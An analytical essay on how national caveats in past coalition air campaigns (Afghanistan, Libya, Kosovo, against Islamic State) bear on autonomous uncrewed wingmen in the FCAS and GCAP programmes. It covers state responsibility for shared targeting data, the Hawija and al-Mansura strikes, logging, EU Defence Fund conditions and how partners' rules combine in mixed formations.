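The campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, had no NATO council to approve targets. The United States led an ad hoc coalition and carried out most of the strikes. Many national limits followed the border between Iraq and Syria. British aircraft, for example, bombed only in Iraq until December 2015, when parliament agreed to strikes in Syria. Germany supplied reconnaissance and refuelling aircraft but did not bomb. Planners could accommodate limits based on the border fairly easily, since everyone knew where it was and the Americans could strike on both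 sides.

Some gaps in the coalition had causes other than caveats. In *Big Ambitions on Small Budgets*, a student thesis from Leiden University, Van Eijk found that Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands scaled back their contributions mainly because their small armed forces lacked the capacity to continue. All three stayed on in lesser roles.

### Why do governments impose caveats?

In the largest study of this question, *NATO in Afghanistan*, Auerswald and Saideman drew on more than 250 interviews with senior officials. They graded each large contingent's caveats as tight, medium or loose, mainly by whether its troops could operate in the dangerous south and east and whether they could join offensive operations.

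The grades below cover the European partners in FCAS and GCAP, with three other countries for comparison. Japan did not send a contingent.

| Country | Public support for the mission | Caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 38% | Tight |
| Italy | 37% | Tight |
| Spain | 32% | Tight |
| France | 37% | Medium, then loose |
| United Kingdom | 35% | Loose |
| United States | 57% | Loose |
| Poland | 21% | Loose |
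| Turkey | 18% | Tight |

Most of the polling figures are averages for 2006 to 2008. Italy's comes from a 2009 poll about withdrawal, so it is less comparable. Public opinion does not explain the grades. The mission was slightly less popular in Britain than in Germany, yet British troops had far more freedom. Deaths from terrorism don't explain the grades either, because Spain and Turkey had both suffered attacks linked to al-Qaeda and kept tight caveats.

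Auerswald and Saideman found that a country's form of government better explains the limits it sets. In a coalition government, the less enthusiastic party can demand limits in return for its consent. The other parties have to accept them because, as CIPS's *Ironic or Apt?* notes, the mission would otherwise never start or would collapse. Presidents and single-party prime ministers do not have to bargain like this, so their personal attitudes matter more. Leaders who care most about winning tend to loosen the rules, while those who worry about misconduct or casualties tend to tighten them. France, for example, relaxed its limits after Nicolas Sarkozy replaced Jacques Chirac in 2007.

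The theory explains a good deal, but it is easier to apply after the fact than in advance. Turkey had a single-party government and tight caveats, which fits only if one adds that its leaders were cautious. Denmark had a coalition government and loose caveats, so it matters which parties are in a coalition as well as how many. The caveat grades also describe soldiers rather than aircraft, and they carry over to air operations only partly. Denmark bombed Libya freely, as one might have expected from its record in Afghanistan, but Norway went from "medium" in Afghanistan to heavy bombing over Libya.

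Frost-Nielsen compared the air forces of Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway over Libya. According to Mello's summary, Frost-Nielsen tested explanations for national caveats based on domestic bargaining, relations with allies and leaders' fear of risk, and each fitted at least one of the three countries. Frost-Nielsen concluded that domestic politics helps to explain whether a state imposes caveats, while outside pressure explains which kind it chooses. That is plausible for the Netherlands, which could satisfy its allies by sending fighters and its sceptics by not letting those fighters bomb. But three countries in one short war are a small basis for a general rule.

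If these findings hold for autonomous weapons, a partner's published policy will be a poor guide to what its wingmen are allowed to do in a given war. A German coalition government might forbid autonomous attacks that German policy allows, because one party insisted on it the week before the vote. A new French president might lift a limit that the other partners relied on.

### Did the strictest member set the rule for everyone?

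One party's refusal restricted the whole coalition mainly where the allies had to decide something together. When the UN withheld its approval for strikes over Bosnia, no aircraft could attack, and during the Kosovo campaign an objection to a target could stop all of NATO's aircraft from bombing it. Where each state only contributed aircraft, the others flew the missions it refused. This was usually the case over Libya and in the campaign against Islamic State, and also for the German and Norwegian fighters over Kosovo.

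A joint veto caused delay, most seriously in Bosnia. Routing missions around a reluctant ally caused less delay but put more of the danger, expense and blame for mistakes on the willing allies, though it is hard to say how much more. General John Craddock, then NATO's top commander, said that caveats in Afghanistan increased the risk to every person serving there, but this was his judgement, not a measurement. *Varying Commitments* (2026), a conference paper on peace enforcement, reports that there has been little research on how countries' reasons for joining an operation affect their willingness to use force.

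Caveats may also allow states to send forces when they would otherwise send none. Critics tend to leave out this benefit, and commanders compare a restricted contingent with an unrestricted one rather than with no contingent. *NATO at War* argues that if the alliance obliged its members to join every operation, they would vote against most of them. This is probably why states keep imposing caveats even though, as Ray observes in *(Somewhat) Willing & Able*, they complicate planning and make the coalition less efficient.

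Commanders can work around a national caveat only if another country's forces can take over the task. Over Libya and Iraq, the willing states had enough aircraft, and the United States supported them. Suppose instead that Britain and Italy send a small force of GCAP fighters, each with four wingmen, without American forces. If Italy requires a person to approve every attack and jamming is heavy, the Italian wingmen may be unable to attack for much of the mission. The British wingmen could take over their targets, but only until they ran out of missiles. The commander might then plan the whole operation around the Italian rule, although Britain never agreed to it.

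### When software has to apply the caveat

People applied the caveats in all these campaigns, and they usually had at least a few minutes to do so. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a mission at the American-run air operations centre in the Middle East in which a drone crew got a target in its sights within 15 minutes of the alert. That was long enough for a red card holder to look at the images. If an uncrewed wingman loses its link while hunting a launcher, there may be only seconds to decide and no way to consult a person, so its government's caveat has to be in the software before takeoff.

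Some caveats would be easy to write into software. It can check a border, a time limit or a list of permitted targets more reliably than a tired officer can. "Do not bomb near a town" is harder, because somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as a town and how many metres count as near. Other caveats may be impossible to translate. In 2006 several NATO governments agreed that their troops could leave their assigned areas of Afghanistan "in extremis" (in an emergency). Commanders complained that the phrase was too vague to plan with, and it would be even harder to program.

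Caveats are sometimes vague on purpose, as the language in the Geneva talks is. If two parties in a government had settled on "no offensive operations", a programmer would have to ask them what they meant, and they might find they had never agreed. Undeclared caveats cause a similar problem, because an officer can remember an unwritten limit and refuse a task that breaks it, but software can apply only a written one. Having to write caveats down would at least reveal the hidden ones before the mission, if the government was willing to share them.

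Software also cannot refuse an order for a reason that nobody foresaw. At the end of the Kosovo war, the American general Wesley Clark ordered British troops to block the runways at Pristina airport, which Russian soldiers had reached first. No caveat covered the order, but the British general Mike Jackson refused it, telling Clark, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." An uncrewed wingman in a similar position could follow its rules or fall back on a default such as holding fire, but it could not recognise that a permitted attack had become a grave mistake.

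An uncrewed wingman with a national limit locked into its software could not quietly break that limit, as a Belgian officer did in Afghanistan. Colonel Roger Housen needed guards for trips to a dangerous valley, but a caveat kept Belgian troops in Kabul. When his defence minister refused an exception, he took Belgian troops anyway, knowing that Brussels would probably not find out unless someone died. Governments would welcome the certainty of a locked limit, though a pilot under fire might want to override it.

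The combat cloud could also help find a willing ally faster. If national rules bar the nearest wingman from attacking the launcher, software could offer the target to the next one whose rules allow it. Planners already reassign targets this way, but slowly enough for officers to notice that one country is getting all the difficult ones. An automatic system could send those targets to the least restricted wingmen all night before anyone looked at the pattern. The government with the strictest rule would have kept its own aircraft out of those attacks, but its red card holder would have had no chance to tell the others that a target was a mistake.

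Relaxing a caveat may also take longer if it is written into an uncrewed wingman's software. Today a minister can relax a caveat by telephone, and pilots can fly under the new rule that evening. With an uncrewed wingman, the call will be enough only if engineers have already tested the looser rule as an autonomy setting and the country's lawyers have reviewed it.

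## Who answers when one partner's data guides another partner's weapon?

A caveat in a country's own wingmen does not limit what other countries do with the information its aircraft share. Suppose Germany requires a person to approve every attack, and a German Eurofighter is flying near a British wingman that has a standing order to attack any missile launcher along the coast. The Eurofighter's camera picks up a vehicle, and its software labels it a launcher. The combat cloud passes the track (the vehicle's position, movement and label) to the wingman. Jamming then cuts the wingman's link to its British pilot, and the wingman fires at the vehicle. Nobody approved that attack, and the German pilot may not know that the track ever left the Eurofighter.

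Britain is responsible for its own wingman's attack, no matter whose sensor found the target. Germany could be responsible only for the help it gave, and the legal test for that is fairly demanding.

### When does help break the law?

The test is in Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. Under Article 16, Germany would be responsible if it aided the attack knowing the circumstances that made it unlawful, and if the attack broke Britain's obligations under international law and would have broken Germany's own if Germany had carried it out.

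Passing on the track is almost certainly aid. Goddard lists intelligence sharing among the ordinary ways coalition members help each other. The help must be significant, but it need not be indispensable. Germany therefore could not excuse itself by showing that a British radar would have found the vehicle a minute later, though this might reduce what it owed the victims.

The missing approval does not make the attack unlawful. The approval rule in this example is German policy. It binds German crews because their government ordered it, but it does not bind Britain. If the vehicle was a launcher on an empty road, Britain has probably broken no rule of international law, so Germany has not assisted a wrongful act. The German defence minister might still have trouble in parliament, and sharing the track could break German law if parliament had restricted such sharing in the mission's mandate.

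A government takes a bigger risk when it shares data if it presents its standard of human control as law rather than policy. German officials might prefer to argue that international law requires a person to be able to stop every attack. If they were right, the rule would also bind Britain, and the attack would be unlawful for both countries. Germany would then have helped with an attack it considered illegal, while knowing how British wingmen behave.

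The result changes with the facts:

| What the wingman attacks | Does this break Britain's obligations? | Would it break Germany's? | Is Germany responsible for assisting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launcher on an empty road | No | No, only German policy | No |
| A lorry, after Britain took every feasible precaution | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| A lorry on a busy road, where tests had shown that most "launchers" would be lorries | Probably | Probably | Possibly, if Germany knew the test results |
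| A launcher, after Germany alone has joined a treaty against such attacks | No | Yes | Not under Article 16, though the treaty itself may forbid the help |

Germany's responsibility in the case of the busy road depends on what it knew, and lawyers disagree about how much it has to know. The Commission's commentary requires the helping state to intend to facilitate the wrongful act. Germany shares tracks so that its allies can hit launchers, so under that standard it would probably escape responsibility even if it knew that many of the "launchers" were lorries. Goddard reports that critics find this standard too restrictive, and that some suggest a lower one in certain circumstances. If knowledge is enough, Germany could be held responsible, particularly if it helped to pay for the tests.

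When partners share test results so that each can review the software properly, they also give each other knowledge that can make them responsible. Goddard thinks a state that chooses not to ask what its partner is doing arguably bears no responsibility under Article 16. This discourages governments from reviewing software carefully, because the partner that did so most thoroughly would be the most likely to be held responsible.

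Automatic sharing makes it harder to prove what Germany knew, because no German official considered this track before the cloud passed it on. A court that looked only at the moment of sharing would find no knowledge. A better test would be what Germany knew when it connected its aircraft to the cloud, and whether it left the connection open after learning of a problem.

Germany's position would be worse if its pilot had ordered the wingman to attack instead of supplying a track. Goddard notes that when forces follow the instructions of two states at once, both states may be responsible for the forces' actions. A state that directs and controls another's unlawful act can also be responsible for the whole act under Article 17, though a suggestion or general influence is not enough. Designers have already considered sharing control in this way. Morabito (2025) quotes Jean-Luc Moritz, the French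 general who headed FCAS, as saying he dreamed of Britain's future fighter taking control of an FCAS aircraft. Partners should therefore make the cloud distinguish clearly between a vehicle's track and an order to attack it.

Governments have accused each other of unlawful assistance. After American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Tripoli in 1986, Libya held Britain partly responsible. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence, an argument it would not have needed if lending a base could never make a state responsible.

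### The duty to ensure respect

A separate argument starts from Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, in which states undertake to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. *Closer to home*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, interprets these words as a duty not to encourage or assist violations by others and a duty to take active steps to bring the parties to a conflict to respect the law. The duty is especially strong for partners in a joint operation because they are well placed to influence each other.

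On this view, Germany would have to act before anyone could prove that it had knowingly assisted a particular unlawful attack. If it learned that British wingmen often mistook lorries for launchers, it should at least warn Britain and ask what Britain was doing about the fault. If nothing changed, it might have to stop sending Britain tracks from busy roads.

Critics read the same words more narrowly. They argue that the governments of 1949 meant each state to control its own forces and people, and that a duty to supervise allies has no clear limit. The United States rejects what it calls an "expansive interpretation", but according to *Closer to home*, it accepts that it should verify its partners' compliance when judging whether assistance or a joint operation is lawful.

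The duty not to encourage or assist violations is better established, because the International Court of Justice relied on Common Article 1 when it held in 1986 that the United States must not encourage violations in Nicaragua. The duty to take active steps is vaguer and more contested, but warning an ally requires so little that Germany could hardly call such a step unreasonable.

The 1949 conventions also contain few rules on choosing targets. Those rules are mostly in Additional Protocol I, which has its own duty to ensure respect, but the United States is not a party to it. The argument is therefore stronger between Germany and Britain than between Germany and the United States. Even so, a German policy does not bind Britain, because the duty to ensure respect covers only existing law.

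Courts have been cautious about enforcing either argument against a state that helps another. In 2005, Germany's Federal Administrative Court upheld the appeal of an army major who had refused to work on military software because it might contribute to the war in Iraq. The court relied partly on Article 16 and expressed grave concerns about Germany's assistance to American and British forces. But the case concerned the major's conscience, so the court did not have to order the government to stop helping.

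A later German case is closer to the combat cloud. Yemeni citizens complained that the United States relayed its drone strikes through its air base at Ramstein in Germany. In 2019 a higher court in North Rhine-Westphalia ruled that Germany had to investigate whether the strikes were lawful and, if necessary, work towards compliance. The Federal Administrative Court overturned this in 2020 because it found German diplomacy and American assurances sufficient. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court also rejected the complaint. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but only if, among other conditions, there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. It found no such danger. One mistaken attack by a wingman would not meet that standard, though a known fault that Britain left in its software for months might.

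British courts refused to consider a similar complaint from Noor Khan, who alleged that location data from British officers had helped the United States carry out the drone strike that killed his father in Pakistan. The Court of Appeal declined because ruling on the case would have meant condemning American conduct. Victims of the wingman's attack might face the same obstacle if they sued Germany, since a German court would first have to decide whether Britain had acted unlawfully.

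### Cluster munitions as a precedent

Allies have already had to work out what help they may give each other when only some of them have banned a weapon. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area. All six partner states have joined it, but the United States has not.

Article 16 would let Germany help the United States use cluster munitions, because the treaty banning them binds Germany but not the United States. Goddard makes the same point about any weapon that only one ally has banned, unless a treaty provides otherwise. The cluster munitions convention does so in its own Article 1, which says a member may never "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the convention forbids its members to do.

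That ban alone could have made it hard for NATO members to fight beside the United States. Article 21 therefore allows parties to the convention to join military cooperation and operations with states outside it that might use cluster munitions. Parties must still discourage the use of these weapons, and may not use them or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is exclusively their own.

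Governments disagree about how the Convention on Cluster Munitions' ban on assistance fits with its permission for joint operations. Norway and many campaigners say Article 21 lets soldiers serve in a joint operation but not knowingly help with a cluster strike. Britain and Japan read the article more broadly and say it can permit some assistance during these operations. British law therefore gives soldiers a defence for acts in the course of such an operation.

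Suppose the German Eurofighter passes its track to an American bomber, which drops cluster munitions on the launcher. On the narrow view, Germany has broken the convention if it knew which weapon the bomber would use. On the broad view, Germany probably has not broken it, because it did not ask for cluster munitions and did not control the choice of weapon. The narrow view better fits the ban's words "under any circumstances", while the broad view explains why the negotiators listed particular acts that Article 21 does not permit. States have not settled which view is right in the eighteen years since the negotiations.

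If only some of the partners joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, the same problem would arise between them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions shows that permitting joint operations is not enough. The negotiators would also need to state whether a member may send a track to an ally's wingman when the member knows that no person will approve the attack. They could, for example, allow members to share a general picture of the battlefield but forbid them to nominate a target for such an attack.

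### German pictures of al-Mansura

Germany has already supplied data for a controversial strike. In March 2017, aircraft from the coalition fighting Islamic State bombed a school building near al-Mansura, west of Raqqa in Syria. German media reported within days that a German Tornado had photographed the building shortly before the attack.

Families who had fled fighting elsewhere were living in the school. Human Rights Watch documented at least 40 civilian deaths, while the UN's commission of inquiry on Syria put the number killed at about 150. Human Rights Watch heard that Islamic State members had been in the building, but the UN commission found no support for the coalition's claim that it had killed some 30 fighters. The commission concluded in 2018 that American forces had failed to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, which is a breach of the law of war.

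If that conclusion is right, the strike would meet two of the conditions in Article 16, because the duty to take precautions binds Germany too. Supplying the pictures could count as aid, though it is unclear how much the planners relied on them. There is no public evidence that Germany knew about the families or about any failure to check for them, so a claim against it would probably fail because of Germany's lack of knowledge.

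Germany had released its images only for operations against Islamic State. The restriction could have stopped another country from using them against the Kurds, for example, but it did not protect the people in the school, because the coalition believed it was attacking Islamic State. Limiting what data may be used for does not ensure that the attacker checks who is inside a building.

### Dutch bombs and American intelligence

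The Netherlands depended on another country's information when two of its F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, on the night of 2 June 2015. The coalition knew the building contained explosives and might blow up, but the blast was far larger than its planners expected and destroyed much of the surrounding area.

An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager reported in January 2025 that at least 70 civilians had died in the Hawija airstrike. According to the Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025), which quotes the findings, the intelligence services had missed a large quantity of explosives. The Dutch detachment had relied entirely on American intelligence, and its team at the air operations centre could barely assess that intelligence for itself. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025)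 adds that the Dutch red card holder had no military lawyer present.

The Dutch officers used the information they had carefully. They asked the Americans to move the attack from nine in the evening to shortly before midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets, and the commission thought this a sensible precaution. But nobody had told the officers about the explosives, so they could not take them into account.

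The commission left it to the courts to decide whether the strike was lawful. The Dutch government maintains that it was, and has apologised for the deaths. It also spent about €4.4 million on community projects in Hawija, which the commission called too little and too late. The case brought by victims and relatives was still pending in July 2026 (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2026).

The Netherlands has had to answer publicly for Hawija, although the missing information was mainly American. Britain would be in a similar position if the vehicle in the earlier example turned out to be a lorry full of people. Its wingman would have fired based on a label from German software, and British officers might have no way to check how the software had produced that label.

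A second Dutch case shows that intelligence that was once correct can endanger civilians when it is out of date. On 22 March 2016, Dutch F-16s bombed a building at the University of Mosul and killed seven civilians, according to the families' lawyers in Prakken d'Oliveira's *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that the Americans had last updated their intelligence seven weeks earlier. That delay was within the coalition's limits. Islamic State members had apparently lived in the building, but two families were moving out of it when the F-16s attacked.

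Since Hawija, the Netherlands has required a national authority, supported by legal and intelligence experts, to approve each strike. Previously, a Dutch red card holder could only stop an attack. In the terms used for human control of machines, the Dutch government has moved from being on the loop to being in the loop. This is an improvement for planned strikes, but a team of experts could not review every track that a combat cloud sends to a wingman.

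### Labels, refusals and logs

A label would let Germany attach conditions to its data. The track could carry an instruction that a person must approve any attack based on it, and the British wingman's software would then hold fire if it had lost its link. The track could also carry the time of the last observation, so that the wingman ignored anything too old. For a moving vehicle, the age limit might have to be a few seconds.

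Labels work only if the receiving aircraft applies them, so Britain would have to build the German condition into its own software. They are also hard to apply when the cloud combines data. Suppose a German camera and a British radar both follow the vehicle, and software merges their measurements into one more accurate track. If the German label applies to the merged track, Germany has restricted an attack that Britain might have made using its own radar. If the label is dropped, Germany loses control over the use of its data as soon as another sensor detects the same vehicle. A fair compromise would be to apply the label only when the attack could not go ahead without the German data, but the software could check this only if it kept the separate measurements.

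Germany can be more certain that its data won't guide a partner's weapon if it refuses to share the data, as it did with some reconnaissance pictures in Afghanistan. But a launcher whose location Germany withholds could shoot down a British pilot. Germany might also withhold an image showing a bus next to the launcher, which would make an attack more dangerous for civilians. Partners could reduce both risks by always sharing warnings and information about civilians, while withholding the precise coordinates needed to aim a weapon. A location accurate to within a few kilometres would let a British pilot avoid the launcher, but a wingman would have to find the launcher again before it could hit it.

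Existing national rules on risky cooperation mostly depend on somebody having time to decide. *Closer to home* describes British guidance on security assistance and on intelligence about detainees. Under this guidance, officials refer serious risks to senior staff or ministers, who may still approve the help. Britain has not published its separate guidance on passing intelligence about people who may become targets of lethal strikes. A minister could decide in advance which kinds of track the cloud may send to which allies, but could not consider each track during a flight.

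After an attack, a log can show who was responsible for what. For the attack on the coast, it would need to record which sensor first labelled the vehicle, how much confidence the software assigned to that label, which conditions Germany attached, who gave the standing order and when the link failed. Without the German part of the record, Britain could not tell whether its wingman had misinterpreted an accurate track or correctly followed an inaccurate one.

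Each country also needs its own copy of the joint log and permission to show it to a court, because a partner that agrees to keep the log secret may be unable to defend itself. In the Hawija case, the Dutch state told judges that it could not produce the file on the target because most of it was classified American information, according to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*. In a preliminary ruling, the judges said the state had to support its claim that it had acted lawfully.

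A record is useful only if people can find it. The Dutch defence ministry told the Sorgdrager commission that it had overwritten a video from an F-16 that flew over Hawija the morning after the strike. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026) explains that the video had been in the mission archives at two air bases all along. A second inquiry found no deliberate concealment and attributed the failure to misunderstandings, staff changes and poor organisation. Such failures would happen even more easily if several air forces and companies each held part of a log.

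Partners must also tell each other when someone reports a mistake. Airwars, an independent monitoring group, raised the Mosul strike with the US military in 2017. The Americans judged the report not credible and did not pass it on, so the Netherlands learned of it only from the press in 2023. Just Security notes that the US command still stands by that judgement, although Dutch investigators have since visited the site and interviewed witnesses.

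The Netherlands now wants its usual military partners to sign a letter of intent on what they should agree on before an operation, including how they share intelligence and handle reports of civilian deaths. For partners with a combat cloud, that agreement should also cover labels and logs. Some governments may be reluctant, because if they keep sharing data after a log reveals an ally's unlawful attacks, the log is proof that they knew about those attacks.

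## Does shared software force every partner onto the strictest rules?

Partners who share data can attach conditions to it, but each still writes its own software to apply them. They have less room to differ when they share software. If Britain, Italy and Japan write one program for their new fighter and Italy won't accept a function, Britain may never get it.

The answer may differ for what the shared software can do, which functions each air force switches on, and what a mixed formation is allowed to do. Suppose the software has a standing-orders function that lets a wingman attack any missile launcher along a stretch of coast. Britain switches it on and Italy switches it off. Italy's rule doesn't change the software or the British fleet. But if a British wingman needs an Italian aircraft to find the launcher, and Italy won't supply targets for such attacks, the wingman can't fire either.

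### The argument for convergence

Neither programme has published an example of partners dropping an autonomous function because one of them objected. The case for expecting it rests on four premises:

1. One code base is cheaper than several, because engineers have to maintain every extra version for decades.
2. Partners share the cost of testing, and none of them wants to pay for testing a function that it will not use.
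3. A partner that has pledged not to develop a function cannot help to build it.
4. Partners agree on the common requirements unanimously, so the partner with the pledge has a veto.

If all four hold, the common software will contain only the functions that every partner accepts.

The premises about cost are sound. Even switches are expensive to test, because ten on/off settings allow 1,024 combinations and a fault may appear in only one of them. Engineers would not try every combination, but they would have to show that the settings don't interfere with each other. High costs still wouldn't rule out a function that only Britain wanted, but Britain would have to pay more for it.

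The pledge and the veto therefore matter more, but both are weaker than they appear. The partners' red lines on development rule out only extreme forms of autonomy, and the GCAP treaty might not let a single partner veto software requirements.

Even a partner with a real veto can only block a decision. If Italy rejects a specification that includes standing orders, Britain can reject one that leaves them out, and then neither gets an aircraft. The outcome depends on which partner needs the agreement more. Unanimity favours the strict partner mainly when the work can go ahead without the disputed function, as is probably usual for an optional one.

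### Settings, modules and separate wingmen

Several air forces can run one code base in different ways by changing its autonomy settings, which answers the argument about cost. Programmers call these settings feature flags. Khachatryan, writing for the Lieber Institute, expects allies who fly the American wingman Fury to rely on feature flags to adapt the aircraft to their national doctrines.

The switches can be quite specific. Kuptel and Williams explain in *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (2014) that a machine is autonomous only in particular functions, such as navigation or fuel management. Design trade-offs, the mission, the surroundings and legal or policy limits determine which ones. A partner could let its wingmen navigate and jam radars by themselves but still require a person to approve each missile launch.

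The same guidance, which came out of a NATO-led project, also advises developers to consider constraints that stop anyone from using a system for illegal actions. Such constraints bind every partner, so it would make sense to build in the limits that all partners regard as law and to use settings for limits that only some have adopted as policy. The partners would first have to agree which limits belong in each group, and Germany might want to treat some limits as law that Britain considers policy.

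A setting doesn't help a partner whose pledge covers development, because the partner has still paid for a program that contains the code it objects to. A separate national module can help, because the shared software would end at an interface and Britain would write the standing-order function with its own engineers and money. Airbus is relying on a similar division when it puts its own mission software into an American drone.

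Britain would then have to test the module alone, and test it again whenever the shared code changed. A partner with strict rules might also object that designing an interface for autonomous attacks is part of developing them. The partners could reduce this problem by keeping the interface general, so that the same kind of message could direct a wingman to photograph a road or attack something on it.

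Separate national wingmen, which GCAP's partners seem to favour, do the most to let each partner keep its own rules, because they leave the others little to veto outside the shared fighter. The argument that shared software forces every partner onto the strictest rules is then strongest for functions deep inside the fighter that engineers can't easily separate.

### A common rule tied to European money

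The European Union has set one common rule on autonomous weapons by refusing to fund some of them. Its European Defence Fund has about €9.5 billion for joint research and development between 2021 and 2027. Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) bars the Fund from supporting the development of "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets. The exclusion applies only to weapons "carrying out strikes against humans", and the Fund may still support early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The article also excludes anything that international law already prohibits.

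All 27 member states voted for the regulation, including France, Germany, Spain and Italy. Turek (2024) notes in *The European Defence Fund* that some of them had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. They may have found it easier to accept as a condition on a shared budget because the condition did not apply to their own budgets.

The wording became narrower during the negotiations. The European Commission's draft mentioned autonomy only in its preamble. Parliament then added a proper exclusion, for which the Greens/EFA group claimed credit in *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry*. According to Turek, Parliament's first version covered lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over how they select and attack individual targets. The final text was limited to human targets and required only the "possibility" of control.

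The word "possibility" could matter a great deal for a wingman. Suppose an air force switches off a setting that requires a pilot to approve each target. The wingman now attacks by itself, but a company could argue that human control is still possible because anyone can switch the setting back on. The regulation defines neither "possibility" nor "meaningful human control", so it is unclear whether this argument would succeed. The chair of the Geneva talks took nearly the opposite approach, under which a wingman might count as autonomous even with its autonomous functions off. The same aircraft could therefore meet the UN definition and still qualify for European money.

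It is also unclear whether attacking a crewed launcher counts as a strike against humans. Turek connects the phrase with proposals to ban "anti-personnel" autonomous weapons, and on that reading the exclusion would probably not cover a wingman that attacks vehicles. But the crew are humans, and a broader reading that includes them fits the wording at least as well.

The Commission checks the ethics of projects before it signs a funding agreement. Companies first assess their own proposals and, under the Commission's guidelines, must state which functions of a weapon will be autonomous. The Commission then screens the proposals and can order a fuller assessment with help from independent experts. It must reject projects that it finds ethically unacceptable. ENAAT (2025), a network that campaigns against the arms trade, complains that the process relies mainly on self-assessments, which it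 calls "a box-ticking exercise". The self-assessment is a weak starting point, since the applicants want the money. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the later checks correct for this, because the Commission doesn't routinely explain how it judges whether a project is ethically acceptable.

The condition limits what the EU pays for, but states can still develop the same weapon with their own money. The Fund normally covers at most 20 per cent of a prototype's eligible costs, or 55 per cent with every available bonus. Governments and companies must pay the rest, and a government could also pay for a separate module outside the project. However, states that co-finance a prototype or plan to buy the product together must agree on common technical specifications. If they want EU money, their common specifications must at least meet the Fund's condition.

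The rule would hardly affect the GCAP fighter, because recipients must be established in the EU or in a few associated countries. Britain and Japan are not among them, so Edgewing could not receive the money at its British headquarters. A German or Italian company developing a national wingman with European partners could receive it.

The Fund runs only until the end of 2027. Its planned successor would repeal the regulation, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026). An earlier draft of the successor's defence rules, the Council's *Revised Presidency text on Chapter VII section 2 (Defence)* (2026), contains no matching exclusion, though one could still go into the new fund's general provisions. Because this common rule depends on a budget, the EU would have to renew it with each new budget.

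### Pressure towards looser rules

Strict partners may also loosen their rules to match the others. The most obvious reason is enemy jamming. If it keeps cutting the links to a country's uncrewed wingmen and they hold their fire each time, the government will find its rule hard to defend, especially after losing a pilot. Germany already accepts that some missile defences must work without anyone approving each shot.

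Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026) that an enemy could also exploit the differences between allies. In a mixed formation, one country's system may fire at a target while another's does not. An enemy could provoke them repeatedly to work out each country's rules and how far it can go against each. Oktenli's examples are of Chinese and Russian pressure on allied forces in general, and none shows anyone probing autonomous weapons in this way. The argument is still plausible, and it gives the stricter ally a reason to change its rules.

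Close cooperation between allies can narrow a government's choices without any threat. In February 2026, more than 200 people from Australia, Britain and the United States tested about thirty autonomous capabilities on Australia's east coast under their AUKUS partnership. Oktenli reports that the three navies had controlled each other's autonomous systems in earlier exercises in the series. The Australian university UNSW (2026) warns that when staff, technology, supply chains and planning become this closely connected, a government's choices may narrow before it formally decides anything.

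Australia's diplomacy is consistent with a pull towards its AUKUS partners' positions. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes the country's position in the Geneva talks as "permissive in form and AUKUS-aligned in substance" and cites working papers that Australia sponsored with Britain and the United States. Still, Australia might have held the same views without AUKUS. Its soldiers also remain under Australian military law whoever commands them, so the pull affects policy and habit more than law.

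Suppliers are another influence. Mako, also writing for the Lieber Institute, notes that European programmes rely heavily on American cloud infrastructure, sensor-fusion algorithms and advanced computing parts, and asks whether European states can enforce their own standards of human control. Mako gives no example of a European government that had to accept a looser rule because of this reliance. A supplier might well offer a stricter setting if enough customers asked for it.

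These pressures probably act later than the pull towards strict rules. A cautious partner has most influence during development, when the others need its money and consent. Threats and allies matter more once a war has begun. Autonomy settings make it easier for a strict government to loosen its rules then, because the function it refused to use is already in its aircraft, tested and paid for.

### What a mixed formation may attack

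A mixed formation can end up with tighter limits than any of its members. The following numbers are invented to show how.

Suppose partners A, B and C fly together. A's aircraft finds and identifies targets, B's fighter gives the orders, and C's wingman fires. Each government applies its own rule to its own part, so all three must permit every attack. Out of 100 possible engagements, A would permit 90, B 70 and C 60.

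Suppose all three rules set a minimum distance between the target and the nearest house. A requires 200 metres, B 500 metres and C a kilometre. The rules are nested, so A and B permit everything that C permits, and the formation can carry out the 60 engagements that C's rule allows. People usually mean this when they say that the strictest partner sets the rule.

Now suppose the rules concern unrelated things. A still looks at the distance from houses, but B wants a recent sighting of the target and C allows attacks only on certain types of vehicle. If each partner's refusals are independent of the others', the shares multiply to 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378, so the formation can carry out an average of 37.8 engagements in 100. C would have permitted 60 on its own, so it loses more than a third of them by joining two allies with looser rules.

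In the worst case, no two partners refuse the same engagement. Of 100 engagements, A refuses 10, B refuses a different 30 and C refuses another 40, which leaves 20 that all three permit. For n partners, the lower limit is the sum of their permitted shares minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Here it is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 − 2 = 0.2. A fourth partner that permitted 80 per cent could reduce this to zero.

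Partners do not all have to follow the strictest rules if one country's aircraft can carry out every step of the kill chain. The commander can then assign each target to a country that permits the attack, much as planners did over Libya.

| How the rules overlap | Every attack needs all three partners | Any one partner can do every step |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | 60 | 90 |
| Independent | 37.8 | 98.8 |
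| No two partners refuse the same engagement | 20 | 100 |

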